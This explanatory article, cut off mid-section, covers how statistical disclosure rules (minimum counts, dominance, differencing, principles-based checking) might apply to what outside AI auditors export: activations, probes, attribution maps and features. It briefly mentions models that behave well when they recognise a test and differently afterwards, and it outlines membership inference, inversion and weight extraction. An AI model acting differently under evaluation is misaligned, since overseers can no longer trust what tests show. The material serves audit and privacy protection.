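# When an audit output discloses too much: applying statistical disclosure rules to activations, attribution maps, probes and features

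## What auditors take away from a model and what it could reveal

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that built it. Some audits only ask the system questions and examine its answers, while others also record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Those numbers can carry traces of private text and of the model itself, which its developer usually wants to keep secret. Statistical offices and health-data services face a related problem when they let researchers work on confidential records. Their staff check each result before it leaves, an established practice called output checking, or output statistical disclosure control. Its rules were developed around tables and regressions, and how much of them applies to the inside of an AI model is an open question.

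Suppose an auditor has spent a month in a developer's offices testing whether a chatbot deceives its users, and she asks to take a file home. The file contains the model's internal values at layer 20 for 500 conversations, 300 that she wrote and 200 from real users' logs. It also contains a small lie detector she trained on those values, ten heat maps showing which words drove particular replies, and a list of fifty labelled "features" with example sentences. Should she be allowed to take it?

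The case is invented, but work of this kind has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess the company's models from within. Goodfire, one of the four, will send researchers to analyse model internals, according to passages of the announcement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may also see training and evaluation data where their work needs it. In such an arrangement, the developer is the custodian, the party that holds the protected model or data and is responsible for what leaves. Anything the auditor takes out is an export, whether or not she publishes it.

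### From text to activations and scores

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and at each layer a token's vector picks up information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a large matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each one and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. It then picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

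The weights are the learned numbers in those lookup tables and matrices. A single weight, such as 0.031 in a matrix of layer 12, means nothing alone, but the billions of weights together define the model. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token of input, for example the 4,096 numbers at layer 20 for "Paris" in "She moved to Paris". Activations change with the input text, while the weights stay the same.

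The auditor used these values to make the rest of her file. An attribution map scores how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the map might give "kill" a score of 0.7 and "Python" a score near zero. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Her lie detector is a probe that multiplies each of the 4,096 values by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and flags a lie when the sum is positive. To get the features, she used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a sparse feature, active on few inputs. A feature that responds mainly to drug doses might be labeled "medication amounts".

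At 400 tokens per conversation, the activations come to about 819 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the probe has 4,097 numbers. But size is a poor guide to harm, since a patient's name and diagnosis fit in a few dozen bytes.

### Seeing and carrying out

How much an auditor may look at is a separate matter from how much she may take away. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) details the standard vocabulary for what she may look at. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits, log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's output probabilities) and activations, and lets the evaluator train the model further on data she chooses.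 White-box access provides all activations, logits and gradients (numbers that show how the output would shift if a weight or an activation changed slightly). It also lets the evaluator alter the internal state and choose the objective for further training. The paper's list of white-box methods does not include taking away a copy of the weights.

Auditors have a reason to want more than a model's replies: a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), one of OpenAI's four assessors, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including model internals, under arrangements that protect intellectual property and security-sensitive details.

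Charnock and colleagues think such access is manageable, partly because the auditor can work on the developer's premises or through an interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. They also warn, citing earlier attack research, that an evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients may make it possible to recover parts of the weights. Keeping the weights on the server doesn't prevent exported results from revealing this information. A request to export gigabytes of activations from a grey-box audit needs more scrutiny than a request to export one percentage from a full white-box audit, even though the white-box auditor saw more of the model.

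### The secure data environment

Health and social research already has a system for checking what analysts take away. Analysts work on the data inside a secure data environment, which British institutions usually call a trusted research environment. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* describes how approved researchers use linked records without names, and how staff check everything before it leaves. Such environments follow the Five Safes, a framework under which the custodian judges separately whether the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs are safe.

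The rules on outputs are the ones that matter for an auditor's file. Under the principles in *SAFE Outputs*, from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data research, a researcher applies to release a file and the custodian assesses it in an airlock, a holding area between the environment and the outside world. The custodian must record how it reached the decision and offer an appeal. Checkers should assume that a file could eventually become public, even if the researcher doesn't plan to publish it. They look for disclosive outputs, which are exports from which someone could learn protected information with reasonable effort and plausible prior knowledge. For tables, they have numerical rules of thumb, such as a minimum number of people behind each figure.

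An embedded AI audit looks much like this from the outside. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research laboratory Transluce, describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's premises, on devices OpenAI provides, with a review of the report before release. But two differences matter for anyone who wants to apply the same rules to audits.

Model auditors and researchers who use confidential data can want different things. *Quantitative Data*, an online guide for output checkers, notes that researchers typically want trends across groups and have no interest in a single person or business. This makes the checker's work much easier, because the researcher loses little when the checker removes a small cell from a table. An auditor, however, may care about exactly one conversation, the one in which the model deceived somebody. The custodian's interests differ too. A health-data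 service protects patients and has little at stake in what a study finds about a drug. A developer that checks an audit export is protecting its users, its trade secrets and its reputation, which is one source of the disputes over what audit reports may contain.

### Three things that can leak

An export can reveal the text that someone fed in during the audit, the data on which the developer trained the model, or the model's weights and architecture. The same number can reveal different things depending on what the reader already knows. Suppose a toy model has a single weight *w*, and its activation for an input *x* is *a* = *w* × *x*. If the export contains *a* = 6, a reader who knows that the input was 3 can work out that the weight is 2, and a reader who knows the weight can work out the input. A reader who knows neither learns only their product.

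Real models have billions of weights and many steps that division can't undo, so only experiments can show how well either calculation works in practice. But the toy case shows why a checker has to ask what the recipient already knows. Inversion means reconstructing the text from internal or output values. It is easiest for someone who can run the same model, because they can guess a text, compute its activations and compare them with the disclosed values. Model extraction means reconstructing the weights or a working copy of the model, and knowing the inputs helps.

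So the 300 conversations that the auditor wrote and the 200 from user logs need different treatment, although their activations look alike on disk. The table below shows the treatment for each source of text. It is inferred from the definitions, and no custodian has published it as a rule.

| Text fed in | Could activations expose that text? | Could they expose training data? | Could they expose weights or architecture? |
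|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the auditor wrote | Nothing private, if she put nothing private in | Only if a prompt draws out a memorised passage | Yes |
| A public test set | Nothing private | They may hint that the model trained on it | Yes |
| Users' conversations | Yes | Only if the developer also trained on them | Yes, though less to a reader without the text |
| Passages from the training set | Yes | Yes, it is the same text | Yes, though less to a reader without the text |

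The answer in the last column is never "no". One reason is that a raw activation reveals part of the model's architecture, because it has as many entries as the model's layers are wide. Charnock and colleagues count this width (the "hidden dimension") among the sensitive details that an evaluator might work out from log-probabilities. An auditor who exports one unaltered activation, even on a prompt as harmless as "hello", discloses the width without any attack, and so does one who exports a probe with 4,096 coefficients. This is less serious if the developer has already published the width, as some do. If the developer has published the weights as well, the last column no longer matters, but the risk to users' text goes up because anyone can run the model and test guesses.

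The first row also needs a caveat, because activations on the auditor's own words may carry some information from hidden instructions. Developers often place these instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text, and each vector picks up information from earlier tokens. A custodian who asks only who wrote the prompt would miss this possible disclosure.

The usual worry about leaks of training data is membership inference, which means judging whether a particular record was in the training data, for instance because the model gives a passage a suspiciously high probability. The auditor's probe also has training data, because it is itself a small trained model. If she trained it on the 200 user conversations, those conversations are its training data, whatever the developer used to train the chatbot.

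Different leaks harm different people. Users whose conversations are in the file need protection from any reader who might recognise them, including the auditor's colleagues and, if the report is published, acquaintances and employers. So do people whose records are in the training set. Authors and publishers of works in that set have an interest in preventing anyone from reconstructing and copying long passages, but they may want membership revealed. A novelist may want evidence that a model trained on her novel, while the developer would prefer to keep it confidential. A checker who treats "training data" as one protected category will not notice that secrecy about membership may serve the developer rather than the author.

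The developer wants to keep weights, architecture and training methods from competitors and thieves, but Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

### Rules for model internals

A brief search found no published output-checking rule written for model internals, which is weak evidence that none exists. *Quantitative Data*, one of the documents closest to the subject, sorts statistics into classes called statbarns, whose members share a mathematical form, risks and remedies. By July 2025 the scheme had 14 classes, 12 of them fully described, from frequencies and medians to survival tables and Gini coefficients. None of the 12 covers activations, attribution maps or sparse features.

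Probes are awkward to classify. The guide divides outputs into unsafe statistics, which need a check before release, and safe statistics, which do not, and it counts the coefficients of statistical models as safe. A simple probe has the same form, so a checker who went by form alone would release it unchecked. But the guide's classification covers only the risk to the people and organisations behind the data, not the risk to a secret model that produced the data.

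Custodians of health data have begun to write rules for whole trained models. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a framework of 28 statements because they think traditional disclosure control cannot adequately handle the new risks. Practice is uneven, and HDR UK acknowledges that its field has no established standards across environments. OpenAI made the same point about embedded evaluations in a statement reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). UK LLC (2026), which runs a trusted research environment, lets no AI model in or out.

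Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* bars researchers from exporting trained models but allows them to export test statistics and "model outputs" that meet the ordinary airlock rules. By analogy, an auditor could not export the probe, because it is a trained model of 4,097 numbers. The 819 million activation values are not a trained model, and whether the auditor could export them would depend on whether a checker counts them as outputs.

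## Minimum counts, dominance rules and differencing

Output checkers deal mostly with tables, which hold either counts, such as the number of women with diabetes in a district, or amounts, such as the total turnover of a region's mining firms. Each entry in a table is a cell, and the people or firms whose data go into it are its contributors. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), British guidance for producers of statistics, covers disclosures about organisations as well as people. Statisticians have written some of their rules specifically for firms.

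### The threshold rule

The main danger in a table of counts is a cell with a count of one. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), has a table of 70 people in which only one woman is single. A neighbour who knows her can find her in the table but learns nothing new from this table alone. A second table breaks the same people down by hours worked. It puts her in the column for 15 hours or less, so the neighbour learns roughly how much she works.

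When a cell has only two contributors, each can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sector with two companies and a published turnover of £1,000,000. Company A knows that its own turnover was £400,000, so it can work out that its rival's was £600,000. If a third company joins and the total rises to £1,200,000, company A can work out only that the other two have a combined turnover of £800,000.

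Custodians therefore apply a threshold rule, releasing a cell only if it has at least *t* contributors, where *t* is three or more. Most set *t* above three. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the minimum at ten. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, raised its threshold to seven in *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023). A guideline hosted by Statistics Iceland gives a range, and Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, found even more variety among secure facilities in the British public sector.

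| Environment | Threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | 10 | Blocks zeros too, and any percentage, mean or median that rests on fewer than ten people |
| OpenSAFELY | 7 | Also requires researchers to round counts |
| Guideline hosted by Statistics Iceland | 5 to 10 for amounts | Counts of firms may go as low as 3 if the researcher has not linked in outside data |
| British public-sector facilities, according to Ritchie | 3 to 30 | One organisation uses 5 by default and 10 for more sensitive data |

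The minimum count of ten is a convention and was not derived from a calculation. Ritchie traces it to a research facility at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which raised its threshold from three to ten in 2003. Its staff had run simulations, since lost, in which the chance of learning something by comparing tables became negligible once the threshold rose above five or so. They chose ten mainly because it was high enough to avoid arguments and researchers would accept it. Other facilities followed, and Ritchie says ten is popular because it is already widely used.

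There is an argument for a minimum count above three, though it doesn't single out ten. Suppose three employees rate their manager from 1 to 5 and the published average is 1.33. The ratings must add up to 4, so they can only be 1, 1 and 2, and the manager knows that nobody gave more than a 2. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) cites work finding that small groups and short scales allow this kind of reconstruction for many statistics, and that the risk drops quickly as either grows.

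sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on amounts, is sceptical of higher numbers. A larger minimum would make sense if several contributors might pool their figures to expose another, but the custodian can't know how many would. If 99 of the 100 firms in a cell are on the stock market and publish their accounts, anyone can subtract those 99 figures and obtain the hundredth. A custodian who took that case as the standard would have to block every cell with fewer than 101 firms. Neither argument yields a number, so a custodian who picks seven or ten is choosing how cautious to be.

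A checker can apply the threshold correctly and still release something harmful because the count is misleading. Five census respondents may be one family, and four doctors' surgeries may answer to one commissioning body. Ritchie's guide treats such groups as a single contributor. Percentages can also reveal small groups that the table doesn't list. In an example from Ritchie's paper on thresholds, a table reports 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, of whom 92% are white. Twelve is above the threshold of ten, but 92% of 12 rounds to 11, so exactly one person is not white. When Ritchie tried the same subtraction on a survey of 4,859 low-paid workers, 13% of the implied cells held only one or two people.

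### Dominance rules

A minimum count also gives little protection when one contributor is much larger than the others. sdcTools describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The cell passes even a threshold of 30, but its total is almost exactly the largest company's turnover, and a rival in the next region will know which company that is.

To catch such cells, checkers sort the contributions from largest to smallest, *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃ and so on, and write *X* for their total. Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, a cell fails if its *n* largest contributions make up more than *k* per cent of the total:

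*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k* / 100) × *X*

Under the *p*% rule, a cell fails if everything except the two largest contributions adds up to less than *p* per cent of the largest:

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* / 100) × *x*₁

Take a cell with four firms, A, B, C and D, whose turnovers are 600, 300, 60 and 40. The total is 1,000.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 | 4 firms | Passes |
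| Threshold of 10 | 4 firms | Fails |
| (1, 85%) | A holds 600 of 1,000, or 60% | Passes |
| (2, 85%) | A and B hold 900 of 1,000, or 90% | Fails |
| *p* = 10 | C and D hold 100; 10% of 600 is 60 | Passes |
| *p* = 20 | C and D hold 100; 20% of 600 is 120 | Fails |

The *p*% rule is based on how closely firm B can estimate firm A's turnover. B subtracts its own 300 from the published 1,000 and gets 700, an upper limit for A's turnover. The true figure is 600, so B's estimate is too high by 100 (16.7%), which is the combined turnover of C and D. That error is enough protection if the custodian sets *p* at 10, but not at 20. The rule uses B's estimate because no other firm that knows only its own turnover can estimate a rival's with as small a percentage error. Firm C, for example, can only put A's turnover at 940 or less.

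Some agencies combine a minimum count with a (1, *k*) rule, which does not check whether the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest by subtracting its own value from the total. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The cell easily passes a (1, 90%) rule, but the smaller of the two firms can subtract its 49,000 and estimate its rival's contribution at 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

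A (2, *k*) rule does account for the trick, and it is closely related to the *p*% rule. *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018) shows that the common rules can all take the form of a limit on how accurate somebody's estimate may be. The (2, *k*) rule measures B's error against the whole total, and the *p*% rule measures it against A's turnover. sdcTools converts between them by setting *p* = 100 × (100 − *k*) / *k*. For *k* = 85 this gives 17.6, just above the 16.7% error in the worked cell, so the cell fails both rules.

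sdcTools prefers the *p*% rule because its (2, *k*) equivalent sometimes blocks a cell needlessly. In its example, the total is 110,000 and the two largest firms contribute 52,000 and 50,000. The smaller one's estimate of its rival is 60,000, or 15.4% too high. That is enough protection at *p* = 10, yet the cell fails the equivalent (2, 90.9%) rule.

B may also know something about the small firms. Under the extended (*p*, *q*) rule, the custodian assumes that B can estimate the combined turnover of C and D to within *q*%, and blocks the cell if *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is less than (*p* / *q*) × *x*₁. If B can estimate that turnover to within 50%, its error about A shrinks from 100 to at most 50, or 8.3% of A's turnover, so the worked cell, which passed at *p* = 10, now fails. Common ownership can have the same effect. If B's parent company also owns C, it can subtract 360 from the total and estimate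 A's turnover at 640, only 6.7% too high. Checkers therefore have to add up each owner's contributions before they apply any rule.

Custodians often publish their thresholds, but sdcTools considers it essential to keep *k* and *p* secret. The worked cell suggests why. If B knows that the custodian released the total under a rule with *p* = 10, it also knows that its estimate of 700 is at least 10% too high. B can then divide 700 by 1.1 and conclude that A's turnover is at most 636, only 6% above the true figure.

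A dominance rule is much closer to trade secrecy than a minimum count is. A custodian uses a minimum count mainly to stop readers from picking one person out of a group. Everybody in the mining business already knows which firm is largest, so the dominance rule instead protects a commercial figure from a competitor who knows the market well. The firm can waive this protection, and in foreign trade statistics, agencies traditionally apply special sensitivity rules only to firms that have asked for them. A developer that wants to keep its weights from other laboratories is in a similar position to firm A, except that the developer is usually also the custodian.

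It is uncertain how often dominance causes harm in practice. Ritchie's guide gives an example with 20 very uneven values, the largest being £2,301 and £624. These still pass the *p*% rule at *p* = 10, because the other 18 add up to 13% of the largest, but they fail a (2, 90%) rule. The guide adds that an attacker has to know that it is the second-largest contributor, and that BP and Shell probably already know more about each other than either could deduce from a published total. However, a checker can't detect dominance from the output alone and needs the individual contributions, or at least the largest ones and the total.

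### Regressions

A regression has no cells to count. A researcher who fits a line to people's ages and wages publishes an intercept and a slope, and normally so many people influence both numbers that a reader can't work back to any one of them, which is why checkers class coefficients as safe. The exception is a regression with almost as many coefficients as people. Suppose the data cover only two people, a woman of 30 who earns £30,000 and a man of 50 who earns £42,000. The line through both points is

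wage = £12,000 + £600 × age

and anyone who knows the woman's age can calculate her salary to the pound.

Checkers therefore calculate the residual degrees of freedom, *N* − *K*, where *N* is the number of observations and *K* the number of coefficients, including the intercept. For the two-person line the result is zero. The usual minimum is 10, according to Ritchie's guide, so a line with two coefficients needs at least 12 people. (By the same count, the auditor's lie detector, with its 4,097 coefficients, would need 4,107 training examples.)

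A regression can pass this test and still disclose the same information as a table of averages. This happens when all the explanatory variables are categories and the researcher includes every combination of them. In one of the guide's examples, a researcher explains hourly wages by whether a person is male, whether the person is white, and the combination of the two. With the intercept, that makes four coefficients, and adding the right ones together gives the average wage of each of the four groups. One of those groups could contain a single person, however large the whole sample is. The guide's remedy is to check such a regression as a table of averages, with a threshold and a dominance rule. Most candidates in an exam for output checkers missed this problem.

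### Class disclosure

Large numbers give no protection at all when everyone in a group has the same value. sdcTools illustrates this with the residents of a small area:

| Residents who work | Married | Divorced | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Part time | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Anyone who knows that a man in this area is married now knows that he works full time, without having to find him in the table. This is class disclosure, and it would still occur if there were 6,000 married people in the first column. The divorced residents have little more protection, because the one who works part time can deduce that the other five all work full time.

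CBS's *Statistical Disclosure Control* explains that an empty cell rules out one combination of attributes for anyone the reader knows is in the table. This is a reason to block zeros, as UK LLC does, but many zeros are harmless. Some are structural, meaning the cell is empty by definition. In 2002 no 16-year-old in Britain earned less than the minimum wage, because the minimum wage did not yet apply at that age. Others, which Ritchie calls evidential, are unsurprising, such as finding no 16-year-olds with university degrees. A count of one in that cell would identify someone, because newspapers would probably have written about such a person.

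A maximum can also be a class disclosure, because it applies to everyone in the data. In Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control*, a set of British course slides, trainees consider the statements that no one in Shetland earns over £50,000 a year, over £5 million and over £500 million. If true, the £50,000 statement would reveal something new about every islander, while the £500 million one would reveal almost nothing. The statements differ only in the amount, so the checker has to know what people in Shetland might plausibly earn.

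### Differencing

The rules so far apply to one output at a time. The same slides contain two tables of people by age and social class, one for everybody and one for people without diabetes. The cells for people aged 65 or over in the higher of two social classes look like this:

| Table | People in the cell |
|---|---|
| Everybody | 11 |
| People without diabetes | 10 |
| Difference: people with diabetes | 1 |

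Both published counts meet a threshold of ten. But subtracting one from the other isolates one person, and anyone who can recognise that person from their age and class learns that they have diabetes.

Averages allow the same calculation. In Ritchie's guide, a researcher reports that the 16 inhabitants of a village earn £49,125 on average, then follows good statistical practice by dropping the highest earner as an outlier and reports an average of £32,400 for the remaining 15. The totals are 16 × £49,125 = £786,000 and 15 × £32,400 = £486,000, so the excluded villager earns £300,000. Two tables with different cut-offs can also disclose an individual. In an example from sdcTools, one table shows six men who work under 20 hours and another, for the same area, shows seven who work under 25, so exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours.

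A reader can subtract within a single table as well. If a sector's production is 56,600 and two of its three subsectors produced 47,600 and 8,002, blanking out the third doesn't hide it, because a reader can calculate that it is 998. Checkers usually have to blank out a second cell or adjust the total. One of the most common reasons UK LLC lists for rejecting a request is that a reader can still work out a hidden count.

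A higher threshold makes differencing less likely to work, since two large groups seldom differ by exactly one person. Ritchie's simulations suggest that the benefit is modest, however. In one set, he generated random residents, tabulated all of them and then only the homeowners, blanked every cell below the threshold, and subtracted one table from the other. With 5,000 residents and a threshold of three, 65% of the runs exposed no group of one or two people. The figure was the same at a threshold of ten and rose to 78% at thirty.

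When Ritchie instead counted every exposed group smaller than the threshold as a failure, the share of runs with no failures fell from 65% at a threshold of three to 20% at a threshold of thirty. Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because an exposed group of 25 counts as a failure at a threshold of thirty but not at three. The results were more reassuring on the three real datasets he tried, where no groups of one or two were exposed in this way.

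No checker can prove that a table is safe from differencing because, as Ritchie points out, that would require knowledge of every other table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. A statistical office can plan its tables together, but researchers request whatever their projects need, so most research facilities aim only to make accidental disclosure unlikely. An alternative is perturbation, making small random changes to the counts. ONS generally recommends it, partly because subtracting one perturbed table from another no longer reliably gives the true difference.

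### Who the contributors are

All these calculations need a list of contributors. The checker has to know what counts as one unit, whether a person, a household or a company, and how many units contribute to each number. There also have to be enough units, and they have to be different enough, that none can be singled out. In a survey, the units are usually easy to identify and count because each row of the data is one respondent.

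The auditor's file does not have one row per user. A 400-token conversation produces 400 activation vectors at layer 20, so a checker who counted vectors would find forty times the minimum of ten, even though a single user wrote all the private text. Counting conversations would be better, but the 200 conversations from the logs could come from 200 users or from 20. The dominance rules also require that no contribution be negative, and activation values are often negative.

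Minimum counts can group a user's data with other users' data, but they don't group the model's weights with those of other models. Every activation in the file comes from the same model, which has one owner. If the auditor averages over more conversations, she combines each user's data with that of more users, but the result still describes only one model. If she exports more separate activations, she may give an attacker more evidence about that model's weights.

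## Checking by principle, and its extension to trained models

A numerical rule can block a harmless table or pass a harmful one, and custodians differ on what a checker may do about it. In rules-based checking, the checker releases every table that meets the rules and no others. In principles-based checking, the same rules are rules of thumb, so the researcher can argue for an exception, and the checker may release a table that breaks a rule or withhold one that meets them all.

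Suppose a researcher has followed 4,000 patients on a new blood-pressure drug, and seven developed liver failure. This is her main finding, but under rules-based checking she can't report it because the custodian's threshold for releasing a count is ten. She could add the 40 patients who had milder liver problems and report 47, which passes, but doctors who read her paper would not learn how often the drug does serious harm.

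Under principles-based checking, she can ask for an exception. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) reports that most British environments work this way and allow exceptions for outputs that are important and not disclosive. She might argue that the 4,000 are a sample from the whole country, that the table gives no ages or hospitals, and that a reader who knows somebody with liver failure can't tell whether that person was in the study. The checker would look for other tables from the project that could isolate one of the seven, and would then probably release the count and record the reason. If she asked for the seven broken down by hospital, the checker would probably refuse, because staff at a hospital with a single case would know who it was.

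A checker can also use discretion to block a table that meets the threshold. If all twelve patients at a small clinic have the same infection, the table passes a threshold of ten, but a principles-based checker can still block it.

### Can checkers be trusted to judge?

The main argument for judgement is that a fixed threshold high enough to stop all harmful tables also blocks harmless results. A custodian who allows exceptions can set the threshold high and let researchers argue for the results that matter. Judgement also works better for new kinds of output, because a rules-based checker can't assess them until someone has written a rule for each kind.

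The usual argument for fixed rules is that untrained staff, or a computer, can apply them cheaply. Green and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice. They write that every rules-based service allows informal exceptions, so it needs trained staff anyway. Some services ignore the rules that don't suit them. Services may then treat researchers unequally, because nobody has written down the grounds for an exception.

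Relying on judgement has its own drawbacks. Researchers and checkers both need training, two checkers may disagree, and managers of confidential data tend to dislike a system that makes them answerable for subjective decisions. Green and colleagues also warn that checkers have an incentive to overprotect, because they may be blamed for releasing something harmful, but few people will notice if they withhold a useful table.

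The best operational evidence comes from the research facility at ONS, where staff developed the principles-based approach. At its peak the facility handled about 2,500 requests a year, and the checker on duty generally needed no more than half an hour a day. About twenty people worked as checkers over seven years. Periodic comparisons showed only slight differences between them, none of which changed outcomes, and in one case five checkers independently gave the same opinion on a researcher's output. Staff believed they refused around 5% of requests, though nobody kept figures. Another facility failed to train its new staff, and the quality of its checking fell immediately.

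These reports come from supporters of the approach, and they show only that checkers agreed with one another. All five checkers could agree and still be wrong. To find out how often they were wrong, somebody would have to attack the released outputs and see what leaked. Supporters have proposed this kind of "ethical hacking", but the ONS evidence doesn't include any.

The approach assumes that the researcher is honest, and this assumption is less secure in an AI audit. Green and colleagues consider it reasonable, and there are no known cases of academics maliciously breaching confidentiality in such facilities. But a principles-based checker is unlikely to catch a researcher who deliberately hides data in a complicated output, and data would be easy to hide among 819 million activation values.

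The other assumption is that the checker has no stake in the result. Green and colleagues advise checkers to consider only disclosure risk, not the quality of the research, and mention that government departments can be sensitive about findings on their own work. Under principles-based checking, though, the checker also judges whether an output is important enough for an exception. If the custodian is an AI developer, the checker works for the company that the auditor may be criticising. A fixed rule would at least give the auditor a standard to hold the developer to.

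### Safe and unsafe statistics

Principles-based systems sort outputs in advance so that checkers don't have to argue over every number. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with three questions. Could the statistic reveal something when numbers are low or a value is extreme? Could a reader learn something by comparing it with the same statistic calculated on one more person? Is there any other reasonable risk specific to this statistic? A statistic is safe if all three answers are no.

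Average pay fails the test because the average for one person is that person's pay, and because a reader can compare two averages, as in the village example. A regression coefficient passes if the checker has confirmed that it comes from a genuine regression and not from a table of averages presented as a regression.

The classification depends only on the statistic's formula, not on the data. An average is unsafe even if it covers 100,000 people, and a coefficient is safe even in a study of HIV patients. The checker releases a safe statistic unless she can show that it is disclosive, and withholds an unsafe one unless the researcher can show that it is harmless. For the average over 100,000 people, the researcher can show this in one line by stating the count.

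The scheme saves a great deal of work, but parts of it rest on little research. Of the 14 classes in the 2023 list, six were safe, five were unsafe and three had no status yet. Derrick and colleagues regarded only two of the six safe classes as confirmed: correlation and regression coefficients, and the mode (the most common value). They say "confirmed" can mean that one or two papers support the conclusion. They had extrapolated the status of the other four from related statistics.

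### Why nobody can check a model by reading it

Researchers increasingly train predictive models on confidential records and want to take those models out of the environment where they trained them. For example, a health board might commission a model to help emergency departments decide which patients to see first, and the departments could not use it if it had to stay in that environment.

A decision tree is one of the simplest such models. It uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into final groups, called leaves, and predicts the most common outcome in each leaf. If the researcher allows leaves with only one person, the tree may include a path such as "over 90, female, lives on the island" that leads to a single woman, and the prediction in that leaf is her diagnosis. A tree of the same form with at least fifty people in every leaf would be much less risky. The form of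 an average or a coefficient settles whether it is safe, but the form of a decision tree doesn't.

A checker might notice the woman in a small decision tree, but many models consist of hundreds of trees, and no weight in a neural network corresponds to a particular patient. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that the environments it covered relied partly on manual checks that were probably not adequate. It argues that a checker who finds nothing disclosive in a model has no reason to think the model is safe.

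Some models, called "instance-based", store records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour model keeps the whole training table and makes predictions for a new patient by looking up the most similar old ones. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups and keeps the records closest to it. Anyone who exports such a model's file also exports patients' records. A conference poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), gives two remedies. The researcher can anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or the custodian can keep the model and let trusted users send it queries.

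### GRAIMATTER's recommendations

GRAIMATTER, an eight-month British project that ended in September 2022, made the first detailed review of how to check models before release. Its public summary, *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), considers a careless researcher who leaves personal data in a model, a malicious one who hides data there, and an outsider who attacks the model after release. It concludes that custodians should test a model by attacking it themselves, using data they kept back from training.

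The team could not say what result would count as a pass, because safe thresholds varied with the dataset and the type of model. An expert therefore has to run several tests and interpret them together. The team also wrote "safe wrappers", code that steers researchers towards less risky models, but found that these can't guarantee safety and that custodians still need to run the attacks. For these reasons it left the choice of controls to each custodian. In the full version of the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues (2022) call the recommendations a draft and expect them to change.

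GRAIMATTER also recommends that ethics committees ask at the outset who will eventually use the model and how it will reach them. It advises custodians to budget for specialists, because checking a model will cost more than checking a table for the foreseeable future. A custodian can avoid much of the problem through "query control", which lets users send questions to the model without receiving a copy. Users then can't inspect the weights, and the custodian can watch for suspicious patterns, such as many nearly identical questions.

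### How membership inference works

GRAIMATTER focused on membership inference. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients of its HIV clinic to predict who will miss appointments. Anyone who can work out that a colleague's record was in the training data learns that the colleague has HIV, whatever the model predicts. The attacker can then infer other details in the record.

The attack is possible because models often fit the records they trained on slightly better than other records. The attacker enters the colleague's details and looks at the loss, a number that is small when the model gave a high probability to what really happened. A small loss proves little by itself, because some people are easy to predict. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, deals with this by comparing the loss with what the attacker would expect in each case. The attacker trains perhaps a hundred similar models,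 called shadow models, to estimate how large the loss tends to be with the colleague's record in the training data and without it, and then calculates

likelihood ratio = *p*(loss | record in training data) / *p*(loss | record not in training data)

If models trained with the record typically give the true outcome a probability of about 0.95, models trained without it give about 0.60, and the hospital's model gives 0.94, the ratio is high and the colleague was probably a patient at the clinic.

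### SACRO-ML

Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) built these ideas into SACRO-ML, free software described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. One part works before the researcher trains a model and the other afterwards.

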